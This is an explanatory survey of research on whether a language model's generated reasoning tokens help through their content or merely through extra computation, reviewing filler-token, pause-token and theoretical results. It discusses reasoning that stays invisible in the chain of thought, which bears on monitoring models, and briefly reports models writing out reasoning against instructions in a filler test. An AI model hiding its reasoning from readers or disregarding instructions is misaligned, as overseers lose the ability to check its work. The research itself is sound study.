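# Do a language model's own generated tokens improve its later predictions, or do they only add computation?

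## What a generated token adds, and how the two effects can be measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models answer many questions better when they write out some reasoning first. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and one instance of it a reasoning trace.

When a model writes text before answering, later predictions can use that text, and the network runs many more times than it would for an immediate answer. On the conditioning account, generated tokens help because later predictions use their content. On the compute account, they help mainly because each one gives the model more computation before it answers, and almost any words would do. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, pointed out that the difference matters in practice because developers who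 judge a model by reading its output learn little if the computation that produces the answer is unrelated to the words.

### From a prompt to the next token

A forward pass is one run of the network over the tokens so far, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the whole procedure in equations. Software first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 100,000 entries. The network looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, and these embeddings form layer 0. Almost all current language models are transformers, which then process the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to compute a new vector for every position from the vectors the previous layer produced at that position and earlier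 ones. It computes a query for the position, compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and averages the values at those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. After the final layer, the network converts the last position's vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

A sampling step outside the network then draws one token from the probabilities, or takes the most probable one at temperature 0, and appends it to the list. The cycle repeats, and the new token enters at layer 0 exactly as a prompt token did.

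Because attention only looks backward, a new token leaves everything at earlier positions as it was. Inference software therefore keeps the keys and values of those positions in memory, in the KV cache, and computes only the newest position. In Krishnamurthy's notation the cache $S_t$ and the next token fix the next cache,

$$S_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}_\theta(S_t, x_{t+1}),$$

with no randomness in the step. Chance enters only when the sampler draws the token. The cache saves work and holds nothing extra: *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports a difference of exactly zero between cached keys and values and fresh ones computed from the vectors that enter each layer.

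### Width from filler, depth from sampled tokens

Results inside a transformer can travel only up to higher layers and forward to later positions. A vector at layer 20 can feed layer 21 at its own position and every later position, but it can never feed layer 20 or any layer below it.

Filler tokens are tokens with no bearing on the problem, such as 100 dots placed between a question and its answer. Each dot gives the network another column of layers in which to work on the question, and the answer position can read what those columns computed. But a result that appears at layer 20 of one dot is available to the next dot only from layer 21 up. The top layer's output only produces probabilities for the next token, and these go unused because the experimenter has already fixed that token. Filler thus adds parallel computation, work done side by side at many positions. *Compressed Chain of Thought*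 (2024) states that passing in $m$ extra tokens at once raises the number of parallel operations in attention from $O(n)$ to $O(n+m)$, while extra depth comes only from tokens decoded one after another.

A sampled token, unlike a filler dot, compresses the result of a full pass into one vocabulary entry and returns it to layer 0, where the whole stack can build on it. This permits serial computation, in which each step needs the finished result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer. The route is narrow, since one choice among 100,000 entries carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the vectors inside the network have thousands of components.

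Those three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, also put numbers on it. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through a readable token, counted in elementary operations such as one addition. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. Doubling the context with dots therefore adds 20 steps to a bound of more than 11,000. One more sampled token starts another pass of the full depth. (These are upper bounds, and the true depth may be a good deal lower.)

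An experiment in *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how depth limits the number of sequential steps small transformers can carry out without a chain of thought. The models were trained to multiply out a list of elements of $A_5$, a group with 60 elements in which the order of multiplication matters. Without a chain of thought, they could track the running product for about 8 elements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Four-layer models that wrote down the running product after every element reached perfect accuracy at every length up to 128. He and colleagues also prove limits on what any filler can compute. Filler can in principle do work that splits into independent pieces, and Pfau and colleagues built tasks of that kind.

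### Generated text and typed-in text

For a fixed model, the internal state depends only on the token sequence, so it doesn't record who chose each token. If an experimenter copies a trace that the model generated into the model's turn (a prefill), the next-token probabilities are the same as when the model generated the trace itself. Krishnamurthy remarks that even the user's prompt has "no special status" once generation starts.

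So a model's authorship of a trace affects its later predictions only through the choice of words. The trace fits the question because the model had already processed the question when it chose those words. The trace also carries the model's habits of phrasing and its mistakes. If someone happened to type the same trace, the model would give the same answers. Conversely, different prompts seem to lead to different internal states, according to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), so one can recover the exact prompt from the state.

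The equivalence holds only if both the tokens and their position match. Boman (2026) notes in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that several token sequences can decode to the same string, so a retyped trace may split into different tokens than the original. A trace pasted into the user's message follows different markers, which makes it a different sequence.

Rounding can also change the generated text. Computers add numbers at limited precision, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and inference software changes that order with the server's load and with how it splits the text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 on a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different completions, which all shared the same first 102 tokens. With software that always adds in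 the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares generation with a KV cache against full recomputation for three open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two methods produced different text in every case at 16-bit precision, but no tokens differed at 32-bit precision.

Chodavarapu and Xu also found higher accuracy with the cache in 8 of 9 conditions. If that held generally, a freshly generated trace and a pasted copy could differ a little in score. But they stopped every output at 128 tokens, which may well have cut off worked solutions, and they do not treat the accuracies as a measure of reasoning ability. The safe course is to feed in every text, including the model's own, the same way.

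### How text without new information can help

There is a puzzle in all this. The generated text is a function of the prompt, the weights and some random draws. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that computing on data cannot increase the information it holds about anything else. Write $X$ for the prompt, $Y$ for the correct answer and $C$ for the chain of thought. With the weights fixed and the draws independent of the answer,

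$$I(Y; C \mid X) = 0,$$

which means that someone who has the prompt learns nothing about the answer from the trace. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) derives this equation for a model that has to diagnose a pupil's misconception from a single answer. A longer chain cannot help there if the pupil's answer fits two misconceptions equally well. New information about the pupil could, such as earlier work, the written steps or another answer. For a sum the result looks even odder. The question already fixes the answer, so there was never any uncertainty for the trace to remove. Yet accuracy goes up.

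The way out is that the theorem assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that drops the assumption. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to run, and ask how well the best member of the family can do:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$

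$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true outcome when given $X$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. $I_{\mathcal V}$, called $\mathcal V$-information, is how much $X$ lowers the best average surprise that predictors in $\mathcal V$ can achieve. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal V$-information equals ordinary mutual information.

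Their example is an encrypted message. The ciphertext contains all the Shannon information in the plain text, since unlimited computation would decrypt it. But it has almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code, and decrypting it creates some. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says nothing is violated, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. They agree on the substance. The inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and $\mathcal V$-information is a different quantity that does not obey it.

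For a language model the natural choice of $\mathcal V$ is whatever one forward pass can compute. The usable information that a trace adds to the prompt is then

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,C),$$

and this can be large although $I(Y;C\mid X)$ is zero. Take 17 × 23 × 31. One pass might give the right product little probability from the question alone and a great deal once the line "17 × 23 = 391" stands in the context.

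The definition uses the best predictor in the family, which can always ignore unhelpful text, whereas an experimenter has one trained model that may use text badly. In either case, the measure can be negative on a single example, meaning the model would do better without the text, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. *ReCEval* (2023) applies this single-example version to each step of a reasoning chain to measure how much that step contributes.

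This argument rules out one version of the conditioning account, in which the trace supplies facts that the model did not have. It does not cover search results or a program's output, which do add new information. A trace written from the prompt alone holds the results of work already done, in a form that the next pass can use. Both accounts are then about computation, but they disagree over whether its results reach the answer through the particular tokens in the trace. Experiments can test this. If the results do pass through those tokens, changing the tokens should change the answer. If not, a row of dots should work as well.

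### Two gains and an invented example

Let $A_{\text{none}}$ be a model's score when it answers at once, $A_{\text{filler}}$ its score after filler tokens and $A_{\text{own}}$ its score after its own text, with the filler as long as the text. Then

$$\text{compute gain} = A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{conditioning gain} = A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{filler}}.$$

The compute gain and the conditioning gain add up to the whole benefit of writing first. In an invented example, a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no text, 48% with filler and 70% with its own text. The compute gain is 8 points (48 − 40) and the conditioning gain is 22 points (70 − 48), for a total of 30.

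The 8 points are fairly easy to interpret as the benefit of extra width. The 22 points are harder to interpret because filler and the model's own text fill the same number of positions, which holds width constant but not depth. The model generated its text over hundreds of passes, each able to use what earlier passes had written, while the filler was entered all at once. The trace may help by writing out a few formulas that a single pass could have recalled, or it may keep a running total in which every entry depends on the one before. Either could produce the 22 points. With a running total, the model performs the extra serial computation by reading its own text, so the two explanations describe the same process. Pasting the trace back in does not separate them, because the copy includes the finished results. Separating them would require a model that runs extra steps in sequence without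 writing words.

He et al. measure something close to the conditioning gain. Their "load-bearing gap" is the accuracy a model loses when an experimenter replaces its finished chain of thought with something else, such as filler of the same length. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.60. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition, it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 0.82.

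A conditioning gain measures how far a trained model relies on its text, which can be much more than the task requires, so gaps of this size do not prove that the tasks needed serial computation. In He and colleagues' experiments, four-layer transformers that had learned to write running products did no better than chance once filler replaced the products, even on lists of 8 elements. Four-layer models trained without a chain handle lists of that length in one pass, so depth was not the obstacle. More likely, the models had only learned to answer from the written products. Similarly, when the same task was given in words, Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 on lists of four with its chain, while no Qwen3 model scored above 0.03 without one. Without a chain, the Qwen3 models did equally badly on groups for which a shallow solution exists.

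### The arms of an experiment, and what can spoil it

Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with four kinds of trace on the same questions. He reports no results, but the design is a good template.

| Arm | What stands between question and answer | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No text | Nothing | The baseline |
| Own text | A trace sampled from the model | The whole benefit of writing first |
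| Correct text supplied | A sound solution, prefilled | The cost of the model's own mistakes, by comparison with own text |
| Slightly corrupted text | The same solution with one step changed | Whether the answer follows the change |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Dots, counting, unrelated prose | Separating the compute gain from the conditioning gain |

The corrupted arm, in which a generated step is altered, is the most direct test of whether the model uses what it wrote. If the answer changes to match the altered step, later predictions used that step. If the answer stays correct, the model may have ignored the text or repaired the error, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two. Boman cautions more generally that a change in the score shows that the system is sensitive to an intervention but does not establish a sole cause, because a change early in the sequence alters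 everything after it.

With 200 questions in each arm and scores near 40 to 50%, the standard error of the difference between two arms is about 5 points if the arms are independent. The invented compute gain of 8 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Using the same questions in every arm and sampling several answers to each reduces the error.

Prompt wording is one of several confounds that can produce or hide a gain. Experimenters often ask for an immediate answer in the no-text arm and for steps in the own-text arm, and the change in instruction may itself affect how the model answers. They can avoid this by keeping the wording fixed and editing only the model's turn.

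A trained preference for thinking mode is harder to avoid. Developers train reasoning models to answer after a block of thinking, and an empty block or one full of dots rarely appears in that training. He et al. force an answer straight after the edited block, so the unfamiliar input may cause some of the drop in accuracy.

Filler is unfamiliar input for most models even outside a thinking block. Pfau and colleagues found that their small transformers learned to use dots only with specific, dense training, so a compute gain of zero can mean that the model was never trained to use filler. If the filler score is lower for such reasons, the compute gain shrinks and the conditioning gain grows by the same number of points. Shuffled text has the same weakness. When He and colleagues shuffled the sentences of a chain, accuracy changed by at most 0.045. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy to the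 level of an empty chain, although 33 to 45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. They attribute this drop to the serial work needed to reorder the tokens. But shuffled tokens are also unlike anything the model saw in training, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

The last confound is the answer leaking into the text. Traces usually state the answer before they end, and after that the model only has to copy it. He et al. kept the first 25, 50 or 75% of each Qwen3-32B trace on the 2024 AIME problems and got accuracies of 13.3, 33.3 and 60.0%. The kept part already stated the answer for 15.8, 38.3 and 68.3% of the problems. A gain from copying is a real conditioning gain, because the model is using the text, but it isn't evidence that the steps before the answer improved the final prediction. To test whether they did, an experimenter has to cut each trace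 before the answer first appears or count the leaked problems separately.

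## Replacing reasoning with meaningless tokens: the tests of 2022 to 2024

Researchers have tried dots in place of reasoning since the first experiments with chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a prompt containing a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, and large models imitated the format when they answered. With eight such examples, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM 540B and from 6.5% to 14.3% for Google's LaMDA 137B.

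To find out why, they changed the examples. In one version dots took the place of the reasoning, so the model wrote a row of dots and then its answer. In another the reasoning followed the answer. A model cannot read what it has not yet written, so any gain from this version would have come from the worked examples in the prompt. A further version kept only the equation. LaMDA 137B scored as follows, in per cent:

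| What the model wrote | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

SVAMP and MAWPS are easier sets of word problems. The final two tasks are joining the last letters of the words in a name and determining whether a coin still shows heads after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

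Dots did no better than an immediate answer, and neither did reasoning placed after the answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why chain-of-thought prompting works. But the dots gave the model much less extra computation than the reasoning did. Wei and colleagues matched the number of dots to the number of characters in the equation, and an equation such as 5 + 6 = 11 has only ten, while the chain of thought for the same problem runs to about 20 words. Comparing dots with equations is fairer because they are about equally long. Equations scored 7.1 points higher than dots on SVAMP and 8.8 points higher on MAWPS, so the content of the text mattered on these short problems. On GSM8K, equations didn't help either, probably because the problems are too hard to turn into an equation in one step.

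### Longer filler, and one exception

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) addressed the length problem by testing different amounts of filler on a 175-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic. For each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, they sampled 100 reasoning traces. They then replaced the reasoning with a string of " ..." tokens (a space and three dots), varying its length in steps of five tokens from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 traces.

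Accuracy did not rise on any task, however long the string of meaningless tokens. It fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA when the string was long. Lanham and colleagues suggest this may be because the model had not seen such input in training.

Only one of the eight tasks, the algebra problems in AQuA, provides much evidence about whether extra computation explains the benefit of a chain of thought, because the others showed little or no benefit. A chain of thought raised accuracy from 28 to 43% on AQuA, but by less than 5 points on six other tasks, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 71 to 66%. The prompt also seems to have put a few dozen tokens of fixed wording between the question and the answer even when the filler string was empty, so the baseline already had some extra positions for computation.

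In a replication later in 2023, models counted or recited the alphabet before they answered. Pfau and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 scored the same with this filler as without it. The smaller GPT-3 models showed no benefit on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, even in the probability they gave to the correct answer, which is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. GPT-4 was the exception, as its accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 percentage points, and the gain held up under a second prompt format. It did not improve at continuing quadratic sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to interpret. Nobody had a good explanation for these results at the time. Some models from 2025 and 2026 also benefit from filler.

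### What the null results showed

Replacing the reasoning trace with an equal number of dots recovered none of the benefit of writing out the reasoning before answering. The gain from extra computation was about zero, and the whole benefit came from conditioning on the trace's content. Researchers therefore took the results as evidence against the view that generated tokens help by adding computation.

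The results show that those models made no use of the extra positions, but not that a transformer is unable to. Training shapes what a network computes at each position according to how much the result helps predict later tokens. In ordinary text, a long row of dots rarely comes before a difficult answer, so training does little to teach a model to work on a problem there. The choice of tasks also matters, because extra parallel computation is little help on a word problem in which each step needs the previous result. The null results also leave open whether extra serial computation would have helped.

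### Pause tokens in training

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, tested the first of these points by including delays in training. They added a "pause" token, which carries no information, to the vocabulary. During pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict general text, they inserted pauses at random in 10% of the positions and did not train the model to predict them. During fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task, they appended 10 or 50 pauses to each question and ignored the model's output until the last pause.

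They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, with pauses in both stages, one or neither. The table gives the better result from 10 or 50 pauses, in per cent, with the standard deviation over five fine-tuning runs.

| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 ± 2.5 | 40.2 ± 3.2 | 55.9 ± 1.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 ± 2.9 | 28.8 ± 2.8 | 34.8 ± 1.2 |
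| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 ± 1.2 | 24.3 ± 1.4 | 26.9 ± 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 ± 0.5 | 6.9 ± 1.0 | 8.5 ± 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 ± 0.1 | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 37.8 ± 0.2 |

The model improved on eight of nine tasks when pauses were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. When they were used only in fine-tuning, it improved on fewer tasks and by less, and some scores fell. Appending ordinary full stops to the questions did not help a model trained without pauses, which matches the result of Lanham and colleagues.

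One might suspect that pretraining with pauses simply produces a better network. Goyal and colleagues checked this by leaving the pauses out again after pretraining. SQuAD accuracy was then 38.4%, so most of the 19.5-point gain depended on having pauses after the question. (A model fine-tuned with pauses does very badly when it gets none, so removing them only at test time would have exaggerated their value.)

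The big gain was on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where extra positions could attend to different parts of the passage at the same time. The gain on GSM8K was one point, about the size of the error. The SQuAD result may not generalize, since it disappeared in a smaller model with 130 million parameters.

### Two tasks on which dots replace a chain of thought

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues looked for tasks on which filler should help and trained small transformers on them from scratch. In their main task, 3SUM, the model must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Each digit position is added separately, without carrying, so 7 + 3 counts as 0. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three numbers add up to 10 and so do the second digits.

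A chain of thought for this task lists the sum of each pair, here 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. If a third number cancels a sum, as 10 cancels 90, the chain contains that number instead. The task suits dots because each entry can be worked out from the original list without the earlier entries. At each dot, the model can attend to two numbers and add them in one layer, then look for a third number that cancels their sum in the next layer. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

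The training set had 10 million examples. Half had a chain of thought between the question and answer, and the other half had a row of dots in its place. The model was a four-layer version of Llama with 34 million parameters. For comparison, Pfau and colleagues trained the same network to answer immediately, using five times as many passes through the data.

On lists of six three-digit numbers, the network could learn the task with or without dots. On lists of twelve, it scored 66% without dots, which is close to chance, and 100% with either dots or the written chain of reasoning. So the extra computation added 34 points, and conditioning on the written reasoning added nothing further, the opposite of what the commercial models had shown.

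To confirm that the dots held useful results, they took a model trained on lists of 14 with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That fits the proposed method, since a list of 14 has only 91 pairs. On an easier version of the task that the network could solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

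In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs of numbers that add up to zero. The digits are shifted by one of ten sets of offsets, and only the last input token identifies the set, so the model cannot count the pairs while it reads the list. Its best scores over five runs were 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a chain of thought that wrote out the original numbers. Filler produced about 90% of the improvement that the chain of thought did. The filler was not quite meaningless here, because it repeated the shifted numbers with dots in between, which gave each filler position a number to work on.

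Learning to use the dots was much harder than these scores suggest. When the 3SUM training data contained only dots and no written chains, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without filler. The final answer was apparently too weak a signal for the network to learn the method. Training on chains of pair sums solved this by specifying what to compute at each position.

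Chains that look more like human reasoning did not have this effect. Pfau and colleagues wrote a second kind of chain, which checks the first digits of three numbers and goes on to the next digits only if the first ones add up to zero, so each step depends on the result of the previous one. They trained nine models on a mixture of these chains and dots, and eight did no better with dots than models that answered at once. The ninth scored over 95% on lists of ten, but it hardly needed the dots, since it still scored 93% with a tenth of them.

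This could explain the null results of 2022 and 2023. Most reasoning in a language model's training text proceeds step by step, and if the 3SUM result generalizes, training on such text doesn't teach a model to work in parallel over dots. The pause-token results fit this explanation less well, because those models learned to use empty positions from ordinary text with no chains of thought. The difference may be due to the tasks. A network may learn fairly easily to attend to more of a passage, whereas 3SUM requires an exact procedure that is useless until every part works.

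### What filler can and cannot compute

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, describes more precisely what filler can do. The relevant class is $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which is defined using circuits built from simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if most of them are. A problem belongs to $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if circuits with some fixed number of layers can solve it for every input length $n$, and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of $n$. Loosely, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input.

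$\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits can simulate a transformer that answers at once, because it has a fixed number of layers and the work in each layer grows polynomially with the input length $n$. Adding a polynomial number of filler dots, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, widens each layer but keeps the number of layers fixed and the total work polynomial, so the transformer stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A chain of thought can take it beyond $\mathsf{TC}^0$ because the number of sequential rounds of computation grows with the length of the chain.

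Pfau and colleagues left open whether filler tokens let a transformer solve every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that they do, for a slightly idealised transformer whose attention heads average the best-matching positions and ignore the rest. A logical formula about positions in the input can express any problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. For a formula with $k$ variables and an input of length $n$, the proof uses $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer of the network then evaluates one more level of the formula for every assignment.

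In 3SUM, for example, the statement "There are three numbers in the list that add up to zero" has three variables, so a list of 12 needs $12^3 = 1{,}728$ padding tokens, one for each choice of three. Each token checks its three numbers, and a later layer checks whether any succeeded. The trained network used only about $12^2 = 144$ tokens, because attention searched for the third number.

In the same month, London and Kanade proved a related result in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. They showed that a constant-depth transformer can compute some functions with pause tokens that it cannot compute without them.

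Tracking the order of five cups through a long list of rearrangements is a more serial problem, because each rearrangement applies to the order left by the earlier ones. The multiplication task of He and colleagues, described above, has the same structure. A model can do some of the work in parallel by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, but longer lists need more rounds. 8 rearrangements take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. Dots can hold the intermediate results, but the number of layers in the network still limits the number of rounds. Most theorists believe that no method can handle lists of any length in a fixed number of rounds, though nobody has proved it. With a chain of thought, the model writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, so each step is a small update to the previous line.

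Merrill and Sabharwal also considered running a block of layers repeatedly. If the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input length, a padded transformer can solve problems like the one with the cups without generating words, though it does need the extra depth.

These theorems show how the demands on a model grow as inputs get longer, and that suitable weights exist. They do not show that training will find those weights, which was the main difficulty with 3SUM, or that a model with dozens of layers will fail on a list of ten rearrangements. They are mostly a reason to interpret the AQuA and GSM8K tests cautiously, because where steps depend on one another, a null result with dots is roughly what one would expect even from a model that uses filler well.

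### Learned extra positions at matched compute

The experimenter also chooses where to put dots and pauses, whether or not the network needs extra computation there. *Thoughtbubbles* (Liu, Murty and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that learns where to add positions. At three points in its stack of layers, the network scores every position. It can split high-scoring positions into copies, and it removes low-scoring copies. At the end, it merges the copies of each token to make one prediction. The network is trained only on ordinary next-token prediction.

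Extra positions add computation, so a fair test needs a baseline that uses at least as much. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained transformers that run three or five copies of every input position through all the layers, which takes slightly more computation than their own design. They compared perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. With 772 million parameters and training on web text, the standard model had a perplexity of 21.22. Threefold copying gave 21.20 and fivefold copying 20.90. Their own learned design reached 20.19 when it could double the number of positions and 19.74 when it could quadruple it.

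On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a long passage, fivefold copying lowered accuracy from 23.9% to 19.9%, while the larger learned version raised it to 29.4%. Copying indiscriminately was therefore of little use, and learning where to copy helped more for the same computation. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from better placement of the copies, because the design also changes how attention weighs each position. The learned version added more copies where the next token was uncertain, but the number fell again where uncertainty was greatest.

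In a larger run with 1.9 billion parameters, perplexity was 12.09, compared with 15.03 for a standard model that this time used less computation. On GSM8K, where both models wrote out a chain of thought, accuracy was 32.1%, compared with 31.5% for the standard model.

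## Meaningless tokens in models of 2025 and 2026

Almost no commercial model of 2022 and 2023 benefited from filler tokens. By late 2025 that had changed, apparently without training aimed at it. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave mathematics problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and forced it to answer immediately. It got 45.2% right. With a count from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, it got 51.1% right, a gain of about 6 percentage points from the added computation.

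Greenblatt's prompt announced the filler and explained that it would give the model extra space to process the problem. Perhaps the announcement alone produced the gain, for instance by suggesting that a correct answer was expected. He checked this by changing the wording:

| Prompt | Filler | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of filler | None | 45.2 |
| Announces extra space to process the problem | Count to 300 | 51.1 |
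| No mention of filler | Count to 300 | 50.4 |
| Announces "distractor tokens" | Count to 300 | 51.1 |
| Announces extra space to process the problem | None | 45.8 |

The gain appeared whenever the filler tokens were present, however the prompt described them. Telling the model there was filler when there was none had almost no effect, so the wording does not explain the gain. What the tokens do is still unclear. They could, for example, allow extra work on the problem or change how the model reads the rest of the prompt.

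Greenblatt found a similar gain when he repeated the problem several times instead of adding filler. Repetition can help for a reason that doesn't apply to filler, because each word in the second copy of a problem can attend to the whole first copy, while words in the first copy can attend only to what came before them. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports tests from February and March 2025 in which repeating the prompt raised accuracy for every model and benchmark when reasoning was off, while padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not. On NameIndex, an artificial task, repetition raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.3% to 97.3%. The similar gains from repetition and filler in Opus 4.5 may therefore have different causes.

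In 2026 Greenblatt turned to questions that chain two or three facts, where the model needs the result of one lookup before it can begin the next. An example is the birthplace of the author of the book that won a certain prize. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on chains of three facts from 18% to 34%. This is a little surprising for a task that needs depth, though three lookups may well fit within the layers of a large network.

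### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran the same kind of test on 13 models. Their main prompt contained ten solved examples, each with filler between question and answer, followed by a new question and the same filler. Where they could, they prefilled both the filler and the word "Answer:", which left the model only the number to produce. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and another was to work out a nested expression with five to seven operations. Each had 1,000 problems. (On a third task, counting the variables in a short program, most of the models were already close to perfect.)

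The table shows accuracy in per cent without filler and with a count from 1 to 100, which takes about 200 tokens.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
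| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

The standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 points here, so changes of 1 or 2 points mean little. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 clearly gained on both tasks, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B gained on neither. None of the seven open-weight models tested improved at nested arithmetic, and all scored below 35% on it without filler. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler helps only when a model can already do some of the task without it.

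The asterisks mark models whose providers do not allow prefilling, so these models had to write the filler themselves. They often wrote out real reasoning instead, against the instructions. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, which probably removed the harder problems and raised the score on the rest. Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its outputs on nested arithmetic, so its 91.7% was measured on roughly a tenth of the problems, and the 30-point rise is not a usable estimate of the gain from filler.

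Opus 4.5 allows a rough estimate of this selection effect, because its provider does allow prefilling. When the model wrote its own filler freely, it reasoned explicitly on 61% of the arithmetic problems and scored 67.4% on the others. With "Answer:" prefilled, it almost never reasoned explicitly and scored 57 to 58%. Selection therefore added about 10 points, nearly as much as the filler did.

The type of filler also matters, and its effect varies by model. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 sequences, including prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states, random tokens and the word "pause" repeated. Almost all of them helped Opus 4.5, and none hurt it. For Qwen3-235B, the effect depended on the examples in the prompt. On multiplication without examples, 100 tokens of filler changed accuracy by 0.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points between types. With ten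 examples, the average was about the same, but the standard deviation was only 1.2 points. The types that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with them. If filler only added positions, one would expect all types to perform about equally.

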